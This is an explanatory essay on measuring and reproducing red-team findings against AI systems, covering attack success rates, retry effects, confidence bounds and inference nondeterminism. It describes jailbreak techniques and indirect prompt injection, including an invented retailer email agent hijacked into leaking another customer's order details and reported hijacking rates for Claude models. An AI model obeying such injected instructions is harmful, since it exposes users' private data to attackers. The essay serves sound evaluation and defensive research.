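# Reproducing, classifying and explaining red-team findings about AI systems

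## What a red-team finding is and who has to believe it

Red teaming an AI system means testing it by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The testers may write a deceptive request, hide instructions in a document that the system will read, or gradually get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions over a long conversation. A red-team finding is a write-up of a resulting failure, with the evidence for it. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and adds that the testers often work with the system's developers.

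Red teaming grew out of military war games and moved into cybersecurity, where teams break into their own employer's or client's systems to find weaknesses before attackers do. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), hardly anyone in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise yet.

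In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature and found it unclear what exactly AI red teaming meant or what role it could play in regulation. They thought the practice was valuable, but warned that presenting it as a solution to every possible risk came close to "security theater".

Red-team exercises differ in what they attack. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, describes the aim as imitating real attacks on complete systems, which goes beyond benchmarks that test a model alone. A complete system includes the model, its standing instructions, its tools, its data and its filters. Outsiders may struggle to confirm a finding about such a system, because they can often rent the same model but seldom have the other parts.

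Failure is also harder to recognise than in a conventional break-in. *AI Red Teaming*, a guidance page from the security non-profit OWASP, says that a conventional system either grants access or does not, while an AI system complies to varying degrees, and that testers try to map where it breaks and under what conditions.

### From attack to summary figure

In an invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent to answer customer email. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as sending email or querying a database.) A red team sends the agent a customer message containing hidden instructions. In 7 of 50 runs, the agent reads the message and sends out another customer's order details.

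This kind of attack is real, and security researchers call it prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in text the model reads so that the model will follow them. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes the indirect form, in which the instructions are inside content the agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. It also presents a method for measuring indirect prompt injection, from a study of 14 models.

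Between the red team's email and the figure "7 of 50" lie several steps, and a doubter can question any of them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set the steps out formally. In their notation, with the final average written out in full:

$$R_i = L(P_i;\phi), \qquad J(R_i;P_i)\in\{0,1\}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i;P_i)$$

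Here $P$ is the prompt, the text that carries the attack. $L$ is the target, and $\phi$ is its configuration, which includes every setting that can change its behaviour, such as the model version, the standing instructions, the tools, and the temperature, a number that controls how random the output is. The target responds to the prompt with $R$. A judge, $J$, scores the response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a crude rule such as searching the text for a certain phrase. A trial is one complete run of one attack. The attack success rate is the average of the judge's scores over $n$ trials, which in the retailer's case is 7/50, or 14%.

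Chouldechova and colleagues built this notation around jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A jailbreak usually alters a harmful request, for instance by adding a line that tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". They say the same ideas apply to other kinds of red teaming, and the retailer's case fits if we read the symbols a little more broadly. The harmful text arrives in somebody's email instead of from the person operating the system, and the response includes both the message the agent sends and anything it writes along the way.

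The retailer's 14% also comes from sending one message fifty times, whereas many published rates come from sending hundreds of different prompts once each. So two teams can both report 14% even though one has found a single attack that works about one time in seven and the other has a collection in which one prompt in seven works every time.

Because OWASP describes a spectrum, the judge's score of 0 or 1 also involves a decision. If the agent reveals the other customer's name but withholds the address, somebody has to decide whether that counts.

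### Getting the same result again

Computer scientists distinguish three ways of obtaining a result a second time. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of the field's research, has defined a term for each in its own journals and conferences. The definition of repeatability below follows ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), and the other two follow its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

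| Term | Who runs the test | With what | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team | The same setup | The red team sends its message to the same agent another fifty times |
| Reproducibility | A different team | The same setup | An outside auditor does so, using the red team's message, settings and judge |
| Replicability | A different team | Its own setup | The auditor writes a new message and a new judge, and looks for the same weakness |

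In 2020 ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match the rest of science. A "replicated" result in a computing paper from 2018 may therefore be what ACM now calls a reproduced one.

An ordinary software bug usually passes all three tests. A conventional program does the same thing whenever it receives the same input in the same state, so if a certain click deletes a file today, it will delete the file tomorrow, on a colleague's machine, and on a stranger's fresh installation. Some bugs are exceptions, such as those that depend on split-second timing. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (2021) cites an estimate that developers may be unable to reproduce about 17% of reported bugs. But that figure covers bugs that developers could not reproduce from the information in the report, and the same paper cites a finding that 49% of bug reports contain no steps for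 reproducing the bug. So some of the 17% are probably stable bugs with bad write-ups.

A finding about a language model that samples its answers can fail the first test, which is whether the red team that found it can repeat it. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw affects everything after it, and in an agent it can affect which tool the model calls. The same red team can therefore send the same email to the same agent a minute later and see nothing wrong.

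An engineer who checks a red-team finding the way they would check a bug may well dismiss a real finding. If an attack works one time in ten, an engineer who tries it once has a 90% chance of seeing nothing, and one who tries it ten times still has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

The solution is to treat the rate as the result and not expect any particular run to recur. *AgentXploit* (2026), which presents an automated tool for attacking AI agents, takes this approach. Its developers fixed and documented the random seeds and temperature settings and froze the software around the model, but they still expect a reproduction "to match distributions and verifier rates rather than individual trajectories". (The verifier is their automatic judge, and a trajectory is the step-by-step course of one run.) They also point out that a company hosting a model can change it, which testers cannot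 prevent.

ACM's definitions allow for this. They require a second team to obtain the measurement "with stated precision", and the 2020 badge rules accept agreement within a tolerance as long as the differences do not change the main claims. In the retailer's case, an outsider should therefore hope to reproduce a rate near 14%, and how near it has to be is a statistical question.

### The people who have to act

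The people who can act on a finding are usually not the people who ran the test, and they need different things from it.

The engineer who must fix the fault needs to reproduce it and then check that the repair has stopped it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers told them that to repair a flaw effectively, they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, which matters because laws differ. A model's name alone narrows down the source of a flaw very little. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the 12 systems nonetheless collected only the name, or left the remaining details to a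 free-text box. For an agent like the retailer's, the engineer also needs the agent's instructions and the tools it had at the time.

The vendor, the company that supplies the model or the agent, has to sort reports before anyone repairs anything. It needs to know whether a report describes a flaw that could cause harm or an incident that has already caused it, and whether the finder has gone public or is about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this last detail was critical for deciding what to handle first, yet only two of the forms included a question about it.

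Some vendors also set a bar for how often an attack must work. OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty programme in March for safety flaws in its products, and it accepts reports of attackers' text hijacking an agent only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". OpenAI uses "reproducible" more loosely than ACM does, to describe how often the attack succeeds, whoever runs it. An attack that worked in 7 of 50 runs (14%) against an OpenAI agent would not qualify, although a leak at that rate could still be harmful.

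An auditor or regulator needs enough material to check the test itself. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. This duty may fall on the company that built such a model, but not on a retailer that only uses it.

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU document on how providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can comply, defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions. A provider can show it, for example, through a successful reproduction by an independent third party, or by securely giving the EU's AI Office the test data, the code and a description of the environment. Under the Code of Practice, providers should also give evidence that the result was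 sound, such as a large enough sample, repeated runs under different conditions, or a measure of how far human judges agreed with one another. Providers may choose among these examples, but the evidence involved is still far more than an engineer would need to start a repair.

The budget holder decides whether to pay for a repair and may have no technical training. If so, they cannot rerun the attack and would learn little from the transcript. To weigh the repair against other uses of the money, they need some idea of who could be harmed, how likely that is, what the harm would cost the organisation, and what the repair would cost and achieve.

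Testing tools supply little of this. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that automatically turns attacks into finding records. Each record contains a severity band from Critical down to Info, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, the attack prompt and the target's response, the method of attack, tags that tie the finding to published security frameworks, and a link to the whole conversation. An engineer could start work from such a record, but a budget holder would find a severity band with no financial figure attached.

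### From examples to numbers

Red teams used to deliver mainly examples. Chouldechova and colleagues write that red teaming traditionally had a qualitative purpose, to learn which weaknesses a system has and which attacks work on it. Such an example needs little further evidence, because anyone who trusts that the transcript is genuine can read it and see that the failure happened at least once.

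Red teams increasingly report success rates, which people use to argue that one system is safer than another, that a new filter has helped, or that one attack method works better than others. To check such a claim, an outsider has to rerun the test or inspect how the first team ran it, rather than just read a transcript. Both depend on what the first team recorded.

Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it releases a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight. Kaur argues, however, that a measured rate of harm depends not only on the model but also on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, how the testers drew their sample, and the threat model, which is a statement of who attacks, with what access and effort, and what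 counts as success. Changing any of those four can change the measured rate even if the model stays the same.

In the retailer's case, a stricter judge might count 4 leaks instead of 7, and a better-worded email might produce 20, with no change to the agent. An outsider who has only the original figure and gets a different one cannot tell whether the agent has changed, the two teams ran different tests, or the first team made a mistake.

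## Theory: what a success rate or a clean result can prove

Two teams can also get different figures by chance, even if they run the same test on an unchanged agent. The retailer's red team saw 7 leaks in 50 runs. If the agent's true leak rate is 14%, the next 50 runs could easily produce 4 leaks or 11.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For small samples and low rates, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

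$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 7 leaks in 50 trials, the interval is about 7% to 26%, so the agent may leak anywhere from one time in fourteen to one time in four. If the team had seen 70 leaks in 500 trials, the rate would still be 14%, but the interval would shrink to about 11% to 17%.

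A colleague who hears about the leak will probably want to see it happen. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are also independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the next, then all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If the leak rate is 14%, a colleague who tries five times has a 47% chance of seeing no leak ($0.86^5 \approx 0.47$). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the colleague needs about 20 tries. But the true rate may not be 14%, and the number of tries needed ranges from 10 at the top of the interval to 42 at the bottom.

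An auditor who repeats all 50 runs can compare the two leak counts with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the leaks between the two teams at least this unevenly. At the usual 5% threshold, any count from 1 to 16 is compatible with the red team's 7. Because that range is so wide, an auditor whose count falls within it has confirmed that the agent leaks but has learned little about how often.

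### What the rate is a rate of

More runs make a figure more precise, but they do not settle what it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues explore this with a hypothetical example in which a research team's new jailbreak succeeds against a system 65% of the time, while an existing jailbreak succeeds 40% of the time. The question is whether the new one is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-team studies with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. The figures describe what happened to those patients. To call the new treatment superior, a doctor must also show that the difference is larger than chance would produce, that the result carries over to other patients, and that three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new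 treatment with three-year survival on the old one, the comparison would be invalid however many patients they studied. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-team studies often make this last kind of mistake.

In statistics, the quantity that someone wants to know is the *estimand*, and the number they obtain from data is the *estimate*. An attack success rate is an estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues define its estimand through a threat model with three parts, $(s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$. The success criteria, $s$, are an ideal verdict on whether a response counts as a failure, which the actual judge only approximates. The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, describes what attackers want from the system and how often they want each thing. The conditions, $\mathcal{C}$, cover the attackers' access, resources and knowledge. With one try per goal, the estimand is

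$$\alpha = P_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(P);P)=1\,\big]$$

or the probability that a goal drawn from the distribution succeeds.

For the retailer, $s$ might be "another customer's personal details leave the company". $\mathcal{D}$ might include stealing orders, triggering refunds and changing delivery addresses, and $\mathcal{C}$ might be an outsider who can send email but cannot see the agent's instructions. The red team tested one goal with one email, so its 14% success rate estimates how often that email extracts an order from that configuration. An engineer can use this figure to check a repair, but it does not measure the agent's general vulnerability, which also depends on goals and attacks that nobody tested.

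Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The quantities that the rates estimate must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each rate must accurately measure its own quantity (measurement validity). A study can use identical procedures throughout and still fail the second condition, for example if one system's developers trained it on the test prompts.

Validity can also fail because of the prompts. An earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues used 160 supposedly harmful prompts and reported success rates above 80% against two OpenAI models in the category "Political Activities". Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against OpenAI's policy. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The high rate may largely reflect answers to acceptable questions. A judge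 that makes more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's can also make two equally safe systems appear to differ.

All six authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI systems. They support their argument with published studies and repeatable experiments, and they limit it to rates that people compare. A red team that only wants to show that a failure exists does not need to meet these conditions.

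### Retries change the quantity

The most common mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss comes from the number of tries. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak, which only varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, succeeded on 89% of prompts against a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model. A rival method reached 31%, but it got one response per prompt, while the new method got eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and succeeded if the best of them did. The two rates therefore measure different things. By the retry formula, a prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

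To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the retries, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts at each of the 49 settings. For each setting, they calculated the share of responses that succeeded and the share of prompts with at least one success among their 49 responses.

On the 13-billion-parameter model, the single-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Raising the temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed and lifted others from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-response average, but the small increases raised the best-of-49 rate because retries magnify small probabilities. A prompt that goes from 0% to 2% adds almost nothing to the single-response rate, but it has a 63% chance of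 succeeding at least once in 49 tries. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the single-response rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings probably do have some effect of their own.

They also sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts to the smaller model unaltered, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original evaluation had reached 88%, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the prompts were barely harmful, so the five-point gap means little. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should show that it beats sending the unaltered prompt the same number of times.

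The number of tries can decide which attack looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna, an open model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of 50 requests with up to 25 responses per request. An attack that wraps the request in a story succeeded on 32% with one response per request. When both could use up to five responses, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. They also did not repeat the full experiment to see how much the figures vary. They recommend plotting success rate against the number of tries, so that readers can compare attacks at whatever number they think is realistic.

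Such a curve would also help the retailer, because email costs almost nothing to send and an attacker can try many times. If the 14% is right and the tries are independent, sending the same message ten times gives an attacker a 78% chance of getting at least one order, and sending it twenty times gives a 95% chance.

### Where the retry formula breaks down

The formula needs independent tries and a constant success probability, and real tests violate both requirements.

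*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test whose hundred responses per request turned out to be "one attempt replicated". The testers had sent the same text each time, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed, so the responses differed only because of tiny irregularities in the serving software. Each was a genuine response from the model, so reading them one at a time could not have revealed the problem. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of tries. In its sound tests, this share was between 0.97 and 1. The retailer's red team could run the same check on its 50 transcripts. It should also make sure that the agent keeps no memory between runs, since that would let one run influence the next.

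Unequal success probabilities cause a different error. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, re-examined data on 159 harmful prompts and 128 mathematics problems, each tried many times. For any single prompt or problem, the formula held. For the average over a whole set, success usually grew much more slowly, because a few very resistant items kept failing long after the others had succeeded. With success probability $p_i$ on prompt $i$ of $m$, the average after $k$ tries is

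$$1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^k$$

and this is never higher than the figure from putting the average probability into the simple formula. In an extreme case, half the prompts always work and half never do. The average is then 50% after one try and still 50% after ten, whereas the simple formula gives 99.9%.

Tests on agents show the same gap. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded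 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Under the simple formula, the rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

So the retailer's red team can use the formula for its one email, but it cannot use the average success rate of a mixed collection of emails to predict what happens after twenty tries at each.

It is possible to predict the growth by modelling the spread of the probabilities. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that the success probabilities across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the estimand above.) For a large number of tries $N$, the average success rate is then approximately

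$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts are highly resistant and that extra tries pay off slowly. From 100 tries per prompt, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe one combination of attack, target, judge and prompt set, and testers must estimate them afresh when any of these changes.

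Related trials also carry less information than their number suggests. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect. If trials come in groups of size $m$, and outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ trials are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Many benchmarks contain families of prompts written from the same template. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, a test of 520 prompts is worth about 153.

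In some reports, it is unclear even what counts as a trial. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that drew such a response (1.2%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 3.1%) but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

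### After the repair

Suppose the retailer's engineers change the agent, and the red team then sends the same email another 50 times and sees no leaks. This is a clean result, meaning that no trial succeeded.

The improvement is probably real. All 7 leaks in the 100 runs came before the change. If the change had made no difference, the leaks would all fall on the same side of it only about 1.2% of the time (Fisher's $p \approx 0.012$). But the test cannot show what caused the drop. If the vendor updated the underlying model in the same week, the engineers' repair may have done nothing.

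Nor does the clean result show that the leak has gone. To find the highest rate that 50 clean runs leave plausible, set the probability of seeing no leaks equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 5.8\%$$

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the leak rate after $n$ clean runs at about $3/n$, which is 6% for 50 runs. An agent that still leaked in 1% of runs would pass the 50-run test 61% of the time. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the team would need 299 clean runs.

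This limit applies only to the email that the team sent. An attacker who notices that it has stopped working will write another. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time in one simulated workplace, but when red teamers developed new attacks for that model, the best reached 81% on tasks held back for testing. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found that the most successful variant of an attack failed on some prompts where other variants succeeded, so a defender who blocks only the reported variant can remain vulnerable to the others. They argue for reporting how success is distributed over the variants. The retailer's team should therefore retest with both the old email and new wordings, and report the results separately.

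A much larger clean result has the same weakness. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, described a public challenge to make an AI assistant leak a secret by sending it email. The assistant's owner, Fernando Irarrázaval, received about 6,000 attempts from some 2,000 people, and none worked. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.05% per attempt, or 0.15% if each person counts as one trial. The second limit is safer because one person's emails probably resemble each other. Both limits apply to further attempts by people like those who took part, and Willison did not regard the result as a guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6. When the same model was operating a graphical interface, attackers hijacked it on 17.8% of first attempts. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted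 coding environment.

### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper limit does not say how much more confident a person should be after seeing a clean result. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Under $H_1$, the system fails at a worrying rate, $p_u$. Under $H_0$, it fails at an acceptable rate, $p_s = r\,p_u$. Kaur mostly sets $r$ to 0.5, so that the acceptable rate is half the worrying one. For $n$ independent trials without a failure,

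$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

After a clean result, the odds that the worrying rate is the true one equal the prior odds multiplied by $\Lambda_0$. A value of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a value of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. Kaur calls the largest shift that one result can cause within a given testing budget the *evidential ceiling* of the test. For a fixed list of prompts, a clean result is the strongest evidence for safety, so $\Lambda_0$ at the largest $n$ the budget allows sets the ceiling in that direction.

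If the tester wants a clean result to multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less, the required number of trials is

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\!\big[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\big]}\;\approx\;\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

The table gives results for a test of 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. Kaur states the evidence in bits, which the table converts into multipliers for the odds.

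| Worrying rate (the acceptable rate is half) | Odds after 0 failures in 520 | Odds after 1 failure in 520 | Clean trials needed to halve the odds | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | × 0.997 | × 1.99 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of about one in a hundred, but very weak evidence against a rate of one in a thousand, because a system with that rate would pass the whole test 59% of the time.

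One failure in $n$ trials has the likelihood ratio $\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$. At some rate, a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight in opposite directions. Setting the two shifts equal gives approximately

$$n\,p_u(1-r)=\ln\frac{1}{r}-n\,p_u(1-r)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p^{\times}=\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

which is 0.133% for 520 prompts, or about one failure in 750. Below that rate, a single failure is the stronger evidence. Above it, the clean result is.

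At a worrying rate of 1%, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, but the table shows that both results *lower* the odds of the worrying rate. A system that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so a tester who sees only one has reason to think that the true rate is lower. Kaur points out that one failure starts to lower the odds when the worrying rate passes twice the crossing rate, about 0.27% here. This effect depends on comparing a failure rate with half that rate, and it does not mean that a failure shows the system is safe.

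The same arithmetic also applies to the retailer's repair. Fifty clean runs multiply the odds that the agent still leaks 14% of the time, rather than 7%, by 0.02. They multiply the odds that it leaks 2% of the time, rather than 1%, by only 0.6. The test is good at detecting a repair that failed outright, but it can easily miss a small remaining leak.

How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur derives the threshold as $\tau = 1/(L\,O_0)$, where $O_0$ is the odds of the worrying rate before the test and $L$ is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If the odds are even and an unsafe release is 100 times worse, $\tau$ is 0.01, and the tester needs 915 clean trials for a worrying rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, even a clean result cannot halve the odds of a worrying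 rate below about 0.0014%. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare, but argues that where one is, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of making the benchmark larger.

Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a red-team campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the probability that it finds one in an acceptable system. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, one campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at a worrying failure rate of 0.1%. If $q_0$ is also 0.9, the campaign is equally likely to find nothing in either kind of system, so finding nothing is not evidence either way, however often the campaign usually succeeds. A campaign counts as a single trial even if an expert sends a hundred messages,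 because the expert adapts each message to the last reply and the messages are not independent.

Kaur's values for $q_1$ and $q_0$ are illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure $q_1$, testers need a system they know is unsafe, and few developers publish such measurements. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and firms in that business benefit when buyers prefer skilled campaigns to fixed lists. Anyone can check the algebra, which Kaur calls elementary, but a buyer should ask for measured rates before accepting that a team's clean result is worth thousands of prompts.

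Testers with access to a model's internals have another way around the limit. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and then corrected for the alteration. For a request $c$ and sampled answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the estimated probability of harm is

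$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i;c)$$

where $h$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the fraction compares how likely the original model and the altered copy are to give that answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This does not contradict Kaur, whose limit applies to clean results from ordinary sampling. But most outsiders only rent access to a model and cannot alter it. The estimate also applies to one exact request, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

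### Whether it can fail at all

Showing that a system can fail at all takes much less evidence than estimating how often it fails. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a system can produce a harmful output under some method of attack with the hypothesis that it cannot. If a testing procedure reports a false failure with probability $\varepsilon$, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can fail by $1/\varepsilon$, which is 100 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. When failures are rare, a clean result barely changes these odds, because a system that can fail will usually pass too.

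For the retailer, the main false alarm to rule out is an invented order. Language models make up plausible details, so a name and address in an email do not prove that the agent took them from another customer's record. The red team can check them against the order database. Once one leaked order matches a real one and a repeat run produces another, the claim that the agent cannot disclose other customers' orders is false, whether there were 2 leaks in 5,000 runs or 7 in 50. But those leaks would not show whether the agent leaks weekly or once in ten years, which also depends on how many people attack it.

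The two questions can have very different answers for the same model. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When the model gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an older model, Llama 2-7B. It refused all 50 of their unaltered requests on a single try, but when they asked each one 100 times, their stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them. They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without removing them, though some of the later successes could be incoherent text that the judge wrongly marked as harmful.

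A vendor may reasonably use a frequency rule, such as OpenAI's 50% bar for bounty reports, to decide which reports to handle first, but a report below that bar can still describe a real failure.

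## Controlled experiments: repeating the same test and judging the same answer again

When a red team repeats its own test and gets a different count, either the target has answered differently or the judge has scored similar answers differently. Experimenters can study these causes separately by repeating the test under fixed conditions to see how much the answers vary, and by scoring one saved set of answers several times to see how much the verdicts vary.

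### Why temperature 0 does not fix the answer

Testers often set a model's temperature to 0 to get the same answer each time they repeat a prompt. At that setting, the software always picks the most probable next token, or word fragment, instead of drawing one at random. On most hosted models, the same prompt can still produce different answers.

Differences between repeated runs can start with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, the result is 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, the result is 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for every token. When two tokens are almost equally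 probable, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traces the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt to batching. A server handles several customers' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so a customer who sends the same prompt twice may get different arithmetic, and can neither see nor control the cause. Many engineers instead attribute the variation to graphics processors, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in a varying order, but the company points out that a graphics processor can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result.

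To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same.

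The fix slows the model down. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the lab's first version and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is still 62% longer than with the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

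A team that runs its own model can turn on this fix, but a retailer that rents a model from a vendor usually cannot. Even with the fix, answers may change with a different graphics processor or software version.

A team measuring a rate still needs its runs to differ, and SGLang allows this by accepting a separate random seed for each request at temperatures above 0. A red team could use fifty different seeds and record them. An auditor with the same server, and tools that respond the same way, could then replay all fifty runs, including the seven that leaked.

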